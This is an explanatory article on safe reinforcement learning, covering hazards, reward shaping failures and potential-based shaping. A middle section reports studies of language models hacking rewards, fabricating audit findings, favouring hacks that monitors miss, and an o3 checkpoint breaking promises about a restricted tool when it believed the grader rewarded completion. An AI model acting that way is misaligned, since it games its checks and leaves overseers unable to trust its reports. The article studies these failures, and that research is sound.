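# Steering reinforcement learners away from hazards with shaped rewards and outside knowledge

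## Why a learner that works by trial and error runs into hazards

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the numerical rewards that follow its actions. The program isn't shown the right action for each situation, so it tries actions, observes what happens, and gradually shifts towards those that brought more reward. A bad trial in a computer game loses the game at most, but on a physical machine it can wreck the machine or injure someone. The program may have to try a harmful action before it has any experience indicating that the action is bad.

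The subfield that works on this problem is called safe reinforcement learning. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, defined it as learning to maximise reward in tasks where reasonable performance or safety constraints also matter, whether during learning, in later use, or both. One common remedy is a shaped reward, in which designers add penalties for dangerous states and bonuses for progress. Another is outside knowledge, meaning any information about the task that the program did not gather by its own trials, such as recorded demonstrations or a teacher's advice.

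### States, actions and the Q-function

The learning program, called the agent, acts on its environment in a series of steps. At each step, the agent observes the current state, such as a robot's position on the floor, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a next state, sometimes partly by chance, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number that can be negative. A run from start to finish is called an episode.

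The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. A reward that arrives t steps from now is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and γ = 1 means no discounting. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. The standard objective is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average return over many episodes.

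A step can pay badly and still lead somewhere good, so the agent needs an estimate of what an action is worth in the long run. The Q-function provides it: Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. Q-learning, a classic algorithm from 1989, starts with arbitrary estimates and corrects one of them after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

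Here s is the state the agent was in, a the action it took, r the reward it received and s′ the state it landed in. The maximum runs over all actions a′ available in s′, so that term is the agent's current estimate of the best it can do from there. If the episode has ended, the term is zero. The bracket is the difference between the estimate based on the latest step and the agent's previous estimate. The step size α (alpha), between 0 and 1, sets how much of that difference the update closes.

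An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might settle on the first tolerable route it found and never discover a better one. The agent therefore has to explore by trying actions whose results are still unknown. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy, the agent picks a random action with a small probability ε (epsilon) and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimate.

### The robot and the stairwell

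Suppose a robot has to cross a floor beside an open stairwell. It receives a reward of −1 for each step and 20 for reaching the goal, with no discounting. The short route takes 4 steps and passes the stairwell. In 1 of every 100 crossings by this route, the robot falls on the last step and gets no goal reward. The long route takes 8 steps and is safe. The stairwell is a hazard, a state the designer wants the agent never to enter, but the reward includes no penalty for falling.

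| Route | Steps | Chance of a fall | Return if it reaches the goal | Return if it falls | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 4 | 1 in 100 | 16 | −4 | 15.80 |
| Long | 8 | none | 12 | – | 12 |

The agent prefers the short route, which is the correct choice under its current rewards. If it falls, it loses only the 20 points it would have earned at the goal, so a fall counts as nothing worse than a wasted trip. If the robot falls with probability p, the short route is worth 16 − 20p on average, which is more than the longer route's 12 until p reaches one in five.

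Q-learning learns this preference from experience, and it has little experience of the stairwell. On the last step of the short route, a success yields −1 + 20 = 19. A robot that has made 30 crossings this way has about three chances in four of never having fallen, in which case its estimates are the same as if the floor were solid. If it then falls once, when the estimate for that last step is 19 and α is 0.1, the update lowers the estimate to 19 + 0.1 × (−1 − 19) = 17, and later successes raise it again. Even if the whole drop reached the start of the route at once, the estimate for the short route would be 14, still higher than the long route's 12, so the robot would take the short route again.

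Exploration can also lead an agent into hazards. A standard teaching example has a path along the edge of a cliff, with a penalty of 1 per step and 100 for stepping off, which also returns the agent to the start. With ε-greedy exploration at ε = 0.1, Q-learning correctly learns that the path along the very edge is best for an agent that makes no random moves. But the agent does make random moves, so it keeps falling despite the heavy penalty. García and Fernández raised the same objection to ε-greedy exploration in helicopter hovering, a common test task, where it can cause one crash after another because the random choice takes no account of risk.

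The proof that Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values requires the agent to visit every pair of state and action infinitely often, a condition that *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) restates. Taken literally, this means that a robot guaranteed correct estimates everywhere would never stop trying the step into the stairwell. No practical system runs forever, but the condition shows that Q-learning depends on information gained by trying actions, including hazardous ones.

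### Safe afterwards, or safe all along

Whether these falls matter depends on where they happen. In a simulator the robot can fall ten thousand times without harm, and the designer only needs it to avoid the stairwell after training. García and Fernández noted that most methods that change the objective had this aim, and that the choice of exploration strategy then has little bearing on safety. A robot that learns on a real floor needs to avoid the stairwell during training too. Complete avoidance means never entering a hazard, either during training or afterwards.

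Recent work ranges from reducing failures to ruling them out. *SHAPO* (2026) takes the goal of safe exploration to be a low total cost over the whole of training, together with a policy that earns high reward and has few episodes of very high cost. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2026) separates limits on average total cost from the stricter rule that no step may ever break the constraint. According to the survey, the stricter rule is hard to satisfy by learning, so engineers often enforce it with an external filter on the agent's actions.

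Two methods from 2026 pursue the strict aim or something close to it. *Safe-Support Q-Learning* (2026) confines the agent to a set of safe states during training and adapts the Q-learning update so that the agent can learn without leaving them. The confining policy is designed by hand or derived from a data set, and in practice the method still allows a small probability of visiting an unsafe state. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) proves that the agent stays safe at every step with high probability. The agent begins in a set of states that the designer assumes to be safe. To decide whether to add a new state, it takes a cautious estimate of a nearby state's safety and subtracts the most that safety could fall over the distance between the two. It adds the new state only if the result still clears the safety threshold.

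That last rule works only if safety changes gradually from place to place. It would work for the stairwell if the robot could measure its distance from the edge, but not if it could sense only whether there was floor under it. Both methods also require someone to mark out safe ground, or safe behaviour, before learning begins.

### Hazards that end the learning

A robot that falls down the stairs loses one trip if a technician can carry it back up, so the hazard is recoverable. If the fall destroys the robot, the stairwell is a trap, which is a hazard from which no later action can recover.

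Much of the theory of exploration assumes an environment without traps. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, described this assumption as ergodicity, which means that from any state the agent can eventually reach any other by following a suitable policy, so it can recover from any mistake. They observed that most physical systems would break before any reasonable amount of exploration was over, and gave the example of a robot helicopter, which cannot recover on its own after a crash. According to Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, the assumption usually takes one of two forms: the environment resets at the start of each episode, or every state is reachable from every other. In both cases the agent can try everything because it can always make up the loss later.

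The stairwell arithmetic above also averaged over many crossings, as if a new robot replaced any that was destroyed. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows what happens without replacement, using a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses 1 per time step. The direct route takes 10 steps but is crowded, and on average one trip in 100 ends with a passer-by wrecking the robot. A detour of 20 steps is safe. The direct route averages about 89 points a trip, compared with 80 for the detour, but a robot that always takes the direct route will almost surely be destroyed eventually and earn no more points.

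The same calculation works for the stairwell. If the robot cannot recover from a fall, it makes its next crossing only if it has survived all the earlier ones, and its expected total over N crossings is 1,580 × (1 − 0.99ᴺ) by the short route and 12N by the long route. The short route has the higher expected total for the first 58 crossings, and the long route has the higher total from the 59th on. An agent that maximises the return of a single episode cannot take this into account, because that return includes nothing after the end of the crossing.

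Repetition also makes it hard to label places as safe or unsafe. Walking past the stairwell once carries a 1% risk of falling, but walking past it a hundred times carries a 63% risk of at least one fall. Moldovan and Abbeel made this point with a small example in which a safe policy and an unsafe one pass through the same state, and concluded that safety is a property of policies rather than of states. They call a policy safe at a given level, say 95%, if an agent that had to abandon it at any moment could still return to its starting point with at least that probability.

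### Changing the goal or changing the exploration

García and Fernández sorted the field's methods by what they alter. One branch changes what the agent optimises, and it includes worst-case criteria, weighted criteria and constrained learning. Under worst-case criteria, the robot would compare −4 with 12 and go the long way round. A known fault of these criteria is that they give full weight to disasters so rare that they may never happen, which can make an agent too cautious to be useful. Weighted criteria subtract some measure of risk from the expected return. Constrained learning caps a separate safety cost, and Kushwaha and colleagues call it the prevalent approach of recent years.

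The other branch leaves the objective alone and changes how the agent explores. One method guides exploration by a measure of risk, for example by favouring actions whose results the agent has so far predicted well. García and Fernández argued that the agent has to learn this measure too, so it gives no protection in the early steps, when the agent knows least.

The other way is outside knowledge, for which they listed three uses:

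- Initial knowledge gives the agent its first estimates, perhaps from a person's recorded crossings, and ordinary exploration then takes over (which is why they thought it insufficient by itself).
- Demonstrations let the agent build a model of the environment from a teacher's recordings and work out a policy from that model offline, without risky trials on the real floor.
- Teacher advice comes while the agent is learning, from a person or a simple controller that supplies actions or information when the agent asks or when the teacher sees a need.

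Shaped rewards seem at first to belong to the branch that changes the objective. *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance* (2022) renames that whole branch "reward shaping". A plain penalty fits the branch exactly. If the designer subtracts P points for every fall, a route's expected return drops by P times its probability of a fall, which is one of the weighted criteria in García and Fernández's survey.

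Other shaped rewards fit these categories less well. García and Fernández conceded that changing the objective also changes exploration, and some extra rewards exist only to aid exploration. *The Mechanism Matters* (2026) explains that one family, which rewards the agent according to changes in a number attached to each state, does not change which policies are best and can only speed up or slow down learning. A shaped reward can also carry outside knowledge. A teacher who presses a button for "good" or "bad" is giving advice in the form of a reward, and *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes families of methods that derive the extra reward from advice, demonstrations or live human feedback.

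A robot that is penalized only for falling down the stairs has to fall before it receives any penalty. Adding a penalty for going near the edge can give it feedback before its first fall, but someone must already know where the edge is.

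## How agents exploit shaped rewards

Designers add bonuses for progress because the task's own reward often comes too late to guide an untrained agent. A robot rewarded only at the goal gets no information about the goal until it arrives, so at first it moves more or less at random. In a corridor with a wall behind the start, a robot that steps forwards or backwards at random needs about 100 steps on average to reach a goal 10 steps away, and about 10,000 to reach one 100 steps away.

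Rewarding partial progress is an idea from psychology, where it is called shaping. *Shaping* (Parr, 2024) gives the example of a dog that has to fetch its owner's slippers. The owner first rewards the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up, and finally for bringing them. The owner can raise the standard as the dog improves, but Parr questions whether it is practical to keep adjusting a robot's reward in the same way. If nobody adjusts the reward, the agent keeps receiving a bonus for the first step long after mastering it, and may earn more by repeating that step than by finishing the task.

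### The bicycle that rode in circles

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used Sarsa, an algorithm closely related to Q-learning, to train an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal a kilometre away. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around the starting point, at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

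A bicycle riding in a circle heads towards the goal for about half of each lap and away from it for the other half. The agent received a reward for heading towards the goal but no penalty for heading away, so it gained reward on every lap without ending up any closer. Randløv and Alstrøm acknowledged that their reward function had rewarded this behaviour.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, works through the arithmetic on a much smaller track, with four positions and a goal beyond the last one. The step into the goal earns a reward of 100, and every other step earns −1. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 to the reward for each forward step between positions. Each of those steps now earns 2, while a step back still earns −1.

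From the far end of the track, riding straight to the goal earns 2 + 2 + 2 + 100 = 106. Riding one step forwards and one step back earns 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the bicycle where it started. After 107 round trips, the agent has earned more than it would by riding straight to the goal. With no discounting and no time limit, the total grows forever, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Discounting can hide the fault. When an agent starts from the far end of the track with γ = 0.99, its discounted return is about 51 for riding back and forth forever and about 103 for riding to the goal, so a well-trained agent finishes. With γ = 0.999, the returns are about 501 and 106, so a well-trained agent never finishes. The bonus is the same in both cases, so a designer who tested it only with γ = 0.99 would have no reason to suspect a fault.

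The same mistake can draw an agent towards a hazard. Suppose the designer of the stairwell robot gives it a bonus of 3 for each step away from the edge but no extra penalty for a step towards it. The robot can step up to the edge for a reward of −1, step back for a reward of 2, and repeat. If each step up to the edge carries a 1 in 100 chance of a fall, the robot can expect to collect about 98 points before it falls. That is far more than it would earn on either route to the goal, so the bonus would lead it to pace at the edge until it fell.

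In all these cases the agent gains net reward by returning to where it started. If the designer also subtracted 3 for each step the wrong way, the round trip on Klassen's track would lose 2 instead of gaining 1. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) generalized this remedy into the rule that the bonus should equal the change in a number assigned to each state. They traced several well-known shaping failures to bonuses that broke this rule.

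### The soccer robot and the racing boat

One failure involved a robot learning to play soccer. A beginner rarely scores, so the designers added a reward for getting the ball. The robot learned to vibrate against the ball, touching it over and over, and never tried to score.

Making the bonus smaller doesn't remove the problem if the match is long enough. Suppose a goal earns a reward of 100 and touching the ball earns 1. A robot that touches the ball ten times a second matches the reward for a goal in ten seconds. If the designer cuts the bonus to 0.01, this takes about 17 minutes, so vibrating still earns more than one goal in any longer match. Parr describes a similar danger for the bicycle if the designer rewards balancing. The rewards add up for as long as the bicycle stays upright, so if turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may do best to keep circling.

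The best-known case is an agent that OpenAI trained in 2016 to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players score by hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *faulty reward functions* explains that the game does not directly reward progress around the course, but the researchers assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where the targets kept reappearing, and circled there. It crashed, caught fire and went the wrong way, yet it scored about 20% higher than human players, according to Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025).

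DeepMind (2020), Google's AI laboratory, described the targets in CoastRunners as a shaping reward that changed the best policy. This description is slightly loose, because OpenAI used the game's own score as a stand-in for winning rather than adding the targets to a reward for winning. That makes the reward harder to repair. The bicycle agent had a real reward for reaching the goal as well as its bonus, so a designer could remove the bonus and still have the right task, though it might be slow to learn. Removing the targets from CoastRunners would remove the score itself.

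### Falling on purpose

An agent can also raise its total reward by ending an episode early. The stairwell robot loses 1 point for every step, a common way to encourage speed. This penalty works as intended if the robot knows the way to the goal. A robot that has not found the goal only loses points as it walks, and falling stops the losses by ending the episode.

Suppose an episode ends after 50 steps if the robot has neither fallen nor reached the goal. A robot that wanders for the whole episode earns −50, while one that walks into the stairwell on its fourth step earns −4. More generally, suppose a robot at the edge of the stairwell would have a probability q of reaching the goal after n more steps. The expected reward is 20q − n for carrying on and −1 for stepping off. If q is 0.5, stepping off is better when n is more than 11. Even if the robot is certain to reach the goal, stepping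 off is better when n is more than 21.

Q-learning can arrive at this preference gradually. Suppose all the estimates start at zero. A fall ends the episode, so the estimate for stepping off settles at −1. An ordinary step leads to another state where each action brings a negative reward, and once the agent has tried all those actions without finding the goal, the best estimate in that state is below zero. The update then pulls the estimate for the ordinary step towards −1 plus a negative number, which is worse than falling. At the edge, the agent now steps off whenever it isn't exploring. The preference spreads back to the states that lead to the edge, and episodes become so short that the agent has little chance of finding the goal.

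The bicycle agent had found a policy that was better under its reward, so more training would only have made it circle more reliably. The falling robot, by contrast, has settled for the best of the few behaviours it knows, although the short route would earn an average reward of 15.80. More exploration could correct this but would cause more falls. An extra penalty for falling would also remove the incentive to fall, provided it exceeds the reward lost on a long, unsuccessful walk.

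### Tuning a reward by trial and error

A designer who catches an agent exploiting a bonus can change the numbers and train again. On Klassen's track, a round trip earns the bonus minus 2, so any bonus below 2 makes the loop unprofitable. That limit holds only for that track. If a shortcut took the bicycle back three positions in a single step, a lap would include three bonuses and four step costs, and the bonus would have to be below 4/3. A designer who chose 1.5 after seeing the agent finish every ride on the first track would find it circling on the second. The discounting example showed that whether a bonus is safe can also depend on the learner's settings. Parr thought that carefully balancing the rewards might work for the bicycle, but called it tricky in practice.

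Developers of language models have the same problem, because they now train these models by reinforcement learning too. The model is the agent, its actions are the text it writes and the commands it runs, and a grader, often another program, scores the result. Exploiting the score without doing the task as intended is called reward hacking. *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a 2026 machine learning conference paper, put language models into four environments with deliberate loopholes, including a flawed proxy for success and a chance to tamper with the reward. The models often learned to use the loopholes without being told to.

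Rosu and Wang (2026) describe several rounds of reward design in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model from Anthropic, as an auditor that questions other models to uncover hidden behaviours. They first rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, then used a pass-or-fail reward on models in which they had planted a hidden behaviour. The auditor learned to exploit both rewards by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it had not established.

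Rosu and Wang then had a judge compare two investigations of the same model and reward the better one. This reward was harder to exploit, although they still had to include models with nothing to hide to keep false alarms down. The best resulting auditor scored 72.7 for audit quality, compared with 68.0 for Claude Opus 4.6, a more capable model. Trial and error produced a useful reward here, but only because the researchers noticed what was wrong with their earlier attempts.

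Penalising the reward hacks that a monitor detects can teach an agent to use hacks that the monitor misses. Suppose a successful hack earns 1 point and the monitor subtracts 2 points when it detects one. A kind of hack that is caught 90% of the time earns −0.8 on average, but a kind that is caught 5% of the time earns 0.9. If an honest attempt succeeds only 60% of the time and earns 0.6 on average, training will favour the hack that the monitor usually misses. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, warned that, for this reason, a monitor that is useful early in training may later fail to detect hacking.

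One proposed method puts the updates that result from detected hacks into a separate set of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, instead of penalizing the hacks. The developer deletes that set afterwards. In experiments with small models and simple monitors, this could prevent even hacks that the monitor had missed, while the model still learned the intended task. Whether the method works for large models is an open question.

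### Models that learn to please the grader

The racing boat had no concept of a score. Training reinforced the actions that happened to raise it. A language model has read about graders, tests and training, so it can work out what a grader is likely to reward and act on that. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) calls this reward-seeking and distinguishes it from reward hacking. The boat hacked its reward without seeking it. A model might instead seek reward without hacking, for example by deciding not to fake a test result because it expects a grader to catch the fake. It would behave correctly for as long as it expected a competent check.

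Reward-seeking is hard to measure when the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that pursues the grader's approval then behaves exactly like one that does what the developer intends. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, distinguished between these two kinds of model by changing what a model believed about its grader.

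The researchers generated thousands of fictional memos, news articles and papers in two sets. In one set, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred the opposite style. The other set reversed these preferences. The researchers trained one copy of a model on each set, gave both copies the same programming tasks, and compared how often each used a given style. If each copy favours the style that the grader prefers in its own training documents, its belief about the grader must be the cause, because the two copies are otherwise matched.

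Højmark and colleagues found that they had to set the grader against another party. In early trials, they described only one party's preference, and models drew conclusions about the others. One model, which they had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured a certain style, concluded that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. The method worked better with two opposed preferences. They tested it on short Python tasks with three models they had trained to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership, and it identified the right party each time.

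They then applied it to checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. Across 14 coding tests, the model's tendency to side with the grader against users or developers generally increased during training. Its preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little.

Another experiment tested honesty instead of coding style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, but it could complete its task only by using that tool. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set described a grader that rewards honesty and a leadership that wants the task finished.

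| Checkpoint of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so the documents about a task-obsessed grader did not make it dishonest. The belief that the grader rewarded honesty changed its behaviour. The early checkpoint broke fewer promises after reading either set of documents, and the researchers suspected that reading so much about honesty had made it more honest regardless of what the grader rewarded. That effect applies to both columns, so it doesn't explain why the difference between them was so much larger later in training.

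Training a model to hack its rewards seems to strengthen its tendency to seek the grader's approval. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026) covers two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained in this way. For gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, the average shift towards the grader's preferred coding style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. It rose far less for the second model, based on Kimi K2.5, which Redwood had judged the weaker reward hacker.

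The o3 result may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the experiment and did not find the effect in Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Højmark and colleagues also limited their claims to the kinds of task they tested. The o3 experiment shows that reward-seeking can grow during training without anyone intending it, but not that reinforcement learning always produces it.

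Designers who want to add reward terms face a problem here that the bicycle did not raise. If a developer added a bonus for honesty to the grader, the late o3 checkpoint might well keep most of its promises on graded tasks, judging by the 9% figure. But it might break them again once it believed that the grader had stopped checking or had started to give more weight to finished work. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against bad behaviour may change a model's beliefs about what earns reward without changing its underlying preferences. Good test results would then be weak evidence of how the model behaves elsewhere.

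*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why such traits spread during training. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework that measures the training pressures making a trait more or less common. The researchers checked the framework on several training set-ups and models. One such pressure may be variety in the training tasks. *Physics of RL*, which uses a much simpler mathematical model, hypothesizes that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely. In that model, enough variety lets reward-seeking take over even if it is very rare at the start.

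If a developer spreads 10,000 training episodes evenly over 10 environments, a trick that works in only one of them gets about 1,000 episodes of practice. With 1,000 environments, the same trick gets about 10. A habit of working out what the grader rewards can earn reward in all 10,000 episodes, however many environments there are.

Varying the training conditions is also the standard remedy for a narrow exploit. A designer who trained the bicycle on both tracks would have discovered that a bonus of 1.5 was too high. Højmark and colleagues expect this remedy to be insufficient against reward-seeking, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will score as well as one that does what its developers intended.

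## Extra rewards that leave the best policy unchanged

Training the bicycle on more tracks exposes a bad bonus only if one of those tracks contains a loop that exploits it. Under the rule that Ng, Harada and Russell proposed, no loop can exploit the bonus on any track. The number that the designer assigns to each state s is known as its potential, written Φ(s) (phi), and is higher for states that look more promising. When action a takes the agent from state s to state s′, it receives the task's own reward plus an extra reward:

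F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is the change in potential over the step, with the new potential discounted once. The method is called potential-based shaping.

Klassen uses it to repair the four-position track. The positions get potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the goal also gets 9, and there is no discounting. A forward step between positions still earns 2, but a step back now earns −1 − 3 = −4. A round trip therefore earns −2, as it did before the designer added any bonus.

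The same happens on any loop. If the agent goes from A to B to C and back to A, its extra rewards are Φ(B) − Φ(A), Φ(C) − Φ(B) and Φ(A) − Φ(C). Each potential is added once and subtracted once, so the sum is zero. A shortcut that takes the bicycle back three positions in one step is now harmless too, because the agent loses the 9 points it earned on the three forward steps.

On a trip that is not a loop, the potentials of all but the first and last states cancel. Riding from the far end of the track to the goal earns 106 with shaping and 97 without, and the difference of 9 is the goal's potential minus the starting position's. With discounting, the extra rewards over T steps add up to γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the first state and s_T the last. As T grows, γᵀ shrinks towards zero, so an agent that never stops collects extra rewards totalling −Φ(s₀), whatever it does.

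### The proof

The proof begins with the Bellman equation, which defines the true Q-function Q* of a task:

Q*(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ max Q*(s′, a′) ]

R is the task's reward, E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. Klassen's version of the argument has four steps:

1. Subtract Φ(s) from both sides.
2. On the right, add γΦ(s′) and subtract it again inside the maximum. This changes nothing, because Φ(s′) is the same for every action a′. The result is Q*(s, a) − Φ(s) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q*(s′, a′) − Φ(s′)) ].
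3. Write Q̂(s, a) for Q*(s, a) − Φ(s), and F for γΦ(s′) − Φ(s). The equation becomes Q̂(s, a) = E[ R + F + γ max Q̂(s′, a′) ].
4. This is the Bellman equation of the shaped task. It has only one solution, so Q̂ is the shaped task's true Q-function.

Shaping therefore lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action is still the best. It also lowers every policy's value in that state by Φ(s), so a policy that was 5 points short of the best is still 5 points short.

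Without discounting, the proof also requires that every policy eventually reach a final state and that this state have a potential of 0. Klassen's goal has a potential of 9, but subtracting 9 from every potential on the track makes it 0 without changing any of the bonuses.

### Whether other bonuses can be safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Unless the designer knows more about the task, any reward change that is not potential-based may make a worse policy look best, apart from multiplying all rewards by a positive number. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain that for every such bonus, there is some environment where it makes a worse policy look best.

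Bonuses that are not potential-based can still leave the best policy unchanged in some tasks. A bonus of 1.5 per forward step was harmless on Klassen's original track and failed only on the one with the shortcut. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, noted that the earlier proofs relied on hand-built counterexamples with particular transition probabilities. His derivation shows that a designer who knows those probabilities has more freedom in choosing a bonus. In a task that never ends, for example, a bonus with the same average for every state and action leaves the best policy unchanged. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) works out the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies in a given task. Potential-based shaping is for designers who do not know how the environment behaves, as is usual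 in reinforcement learning.

### Choosing the potentials

The proof allows any potentials, but some help much more than others. Ng and colleagues suggested setting each state's potential to an estimate of its value, meaning the best expected return from there. If the estimates were perfect, the best action would earn a shaped reward of zero on average and every other action would earn less. The agent could then choose well by looking one step ahead.

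They tested this on a square grid with the start and the goal in opposite corners. The agent lost 1 point per step. A move went in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise, so an agent heading for the goal got about 0.8 squares closer per step. They therefore set the potential to minus the number of squares to the goal, divided by 0.8. On a 10-by-10 grid, the start is 18 squares from the goal and has a potential of −22.5. The agent learned faster with this potential, or with half of it, than without shaping.

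In a harder version, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is the estimated number of steps needed to reach the goal directly. If t is 40, each flag raises the potential by 8. The agent can't collect that bonus repeatedly, because the state records which flags it has.

### Shaping as a choice of starting estimates

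*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proves that changing a Q-learning agent's initial estimates can have the same effect as giving it a shaping reward. The proof compares an agent that receives the shaping reward with one that receives only the task's reward but whose initial estimate for every action in state s is higher by Φ(s). If both have the same experiences, every update changes their estimates by the same amount.

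The bicycle's first forward step shows why. Suppose the shaped agent's estimates all start at zero. It receives a bonus of 3, so the bracket in its update is −1 + 3 + 0 − 0 = 2. The other agent gets no bonus, but its estimate for the next position starts at 3, so its bracket is also −1 + 3 − 0 = 2. Wiewiora extended this equality to every later step by induction.

The two agents also behave alike if their choices depend only on the differences between the estimates in a state, as in ε-greedy exploration. The result assumes a table with a separate estimate for each state and action, and potentials that stay fixed. Under those conditions, Wiewiora advised designers to set the starting estimates instead of changing the reward. He thought shaping might still be useful when the states are continuous and no such table exists.

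This makes potential-based shaping a form of what García and Fernández called initial knowledge, which they considered insufficient by itself, as the stairwell robot example illustrates.

### Low potentials near the stairwell

Suppose the designer gives the squares beside the stairwell a potential of 0 and the rest of the floor, including the start, a potential of 10. The potential is 0 once the episode ends, whether at the goal or at the bottom of the stairs. On the short route, the robot loses an extra 10 points when it steps up to the edge, and the last step brings no extra reward. On the long route, the robot stays on the ordinary floor until the last step, when it loses an extra 10 points.

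| Route | Average return without shaping | Total extra reward | Average return with shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 15.80 | −10 | 5.80 |
| Long | 12 | −10 | 2 |

The short route is still better by 3.80 points. A fully trained robot will take it and fall once every 100 crossings, as it would without shaping. Lowering the potential at the edge to minus a million would not change this, because the robot would regain at the last step whatever it lost on the way to the edge.

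However, the shaping does change the robot's behavior early in training. Suppose all the estimates start at zero and α is 0.1. The robot's first step up to the edge earns −11, which lowers the estimate for that action to −1.1. A first step across ordinary floor earns −1, which lowers the estimate for that action only to −0.1. The robot now avoids the edge except when it explores, even though it has never fallen.

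This early guidance is most useful when the task's own reward already favours the safe route. If the chance of a fall were one in four, the short route would be worth 11 and the long route 12. A robot trained without shaping would have to fall several times to learn this, while one trained with shaping could learn the long route first and visit the edge only on random moves. But if the task's reward favours the short route, shaping only delays the falls. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, observed that potential-based shaping cannot create the incentive to finish at the goal, which has to come from the original reward. An incentive to stay out of the stairwell has to come from the original reward too.

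### What happens when an episode ends

The cancellation leaves one term that depends on the agent's choices, the potential of the state where the episode stops. Grześ showed the danger with an example in which the agent chooses between two final states. The first gives a reward of 0 and has a potential of 1,000, while the second gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential 0, the agent receives 1,000γ for reaching the first and 100 + 10γ for reaching the second, so it prefers the first, despite its reward of 0, whenever γ is above about 0.1.

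His remedy is to treat the potential as zero wherever an episode stops, including any state in which the agent runs out of time. The same state keeps its usual potential when the agent only passes through. Grześ had earlier proposed giving no extra reward on the last step, but that fails because the potentials of the states just before the end can differ in the same way. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) uses a model that reads images and text to supply the potentials. The only requirement it gives for them in tasks with finite episodes is that they be zero where the episode ends.

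Breaking this rule at a hazard amounts to adding a penalty. If the designer gives the bottom of the stairs a potential of −1,000 and the episode ends there, the robot never gets those points back. The short route then loses 10 points on average compared with the long route, so the long route becomes the better choice. The designer may want that change, but the proof no longer applies.

Keeping the rule can also cause trouble early in training. Designers often set the potential to minus the distance to the goal, so it is negative everywhere except at the goal and rises to zero when an episode ends for any reason. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) calculates the effect in a navigation task with lava. Halfway to the goal, a step into the lava earns 0.5 in extra reward, while a step in the right direction earns at most 0.12. Over a whole episode, dying and reaching the goal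 bring the same discounted total of extra reward, so only the task's own reward separates them, and an agent that has never reached the goal has not yet seen that reward.

Müller and Kudenko derived limits on the potentials to avoid this problem. With no discounting, every potential should be higher than the reward for an ordinary step and lower than the reward for the step into the goal. For the stairwell robot, the range is between −1 and 19. The potentials of 0 and 10 are within it, but a potential of −10 at the edge would not be. Falling from there would earn −1 + 10 = 9, so it would look like a good move.

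### Shifting all the potentials

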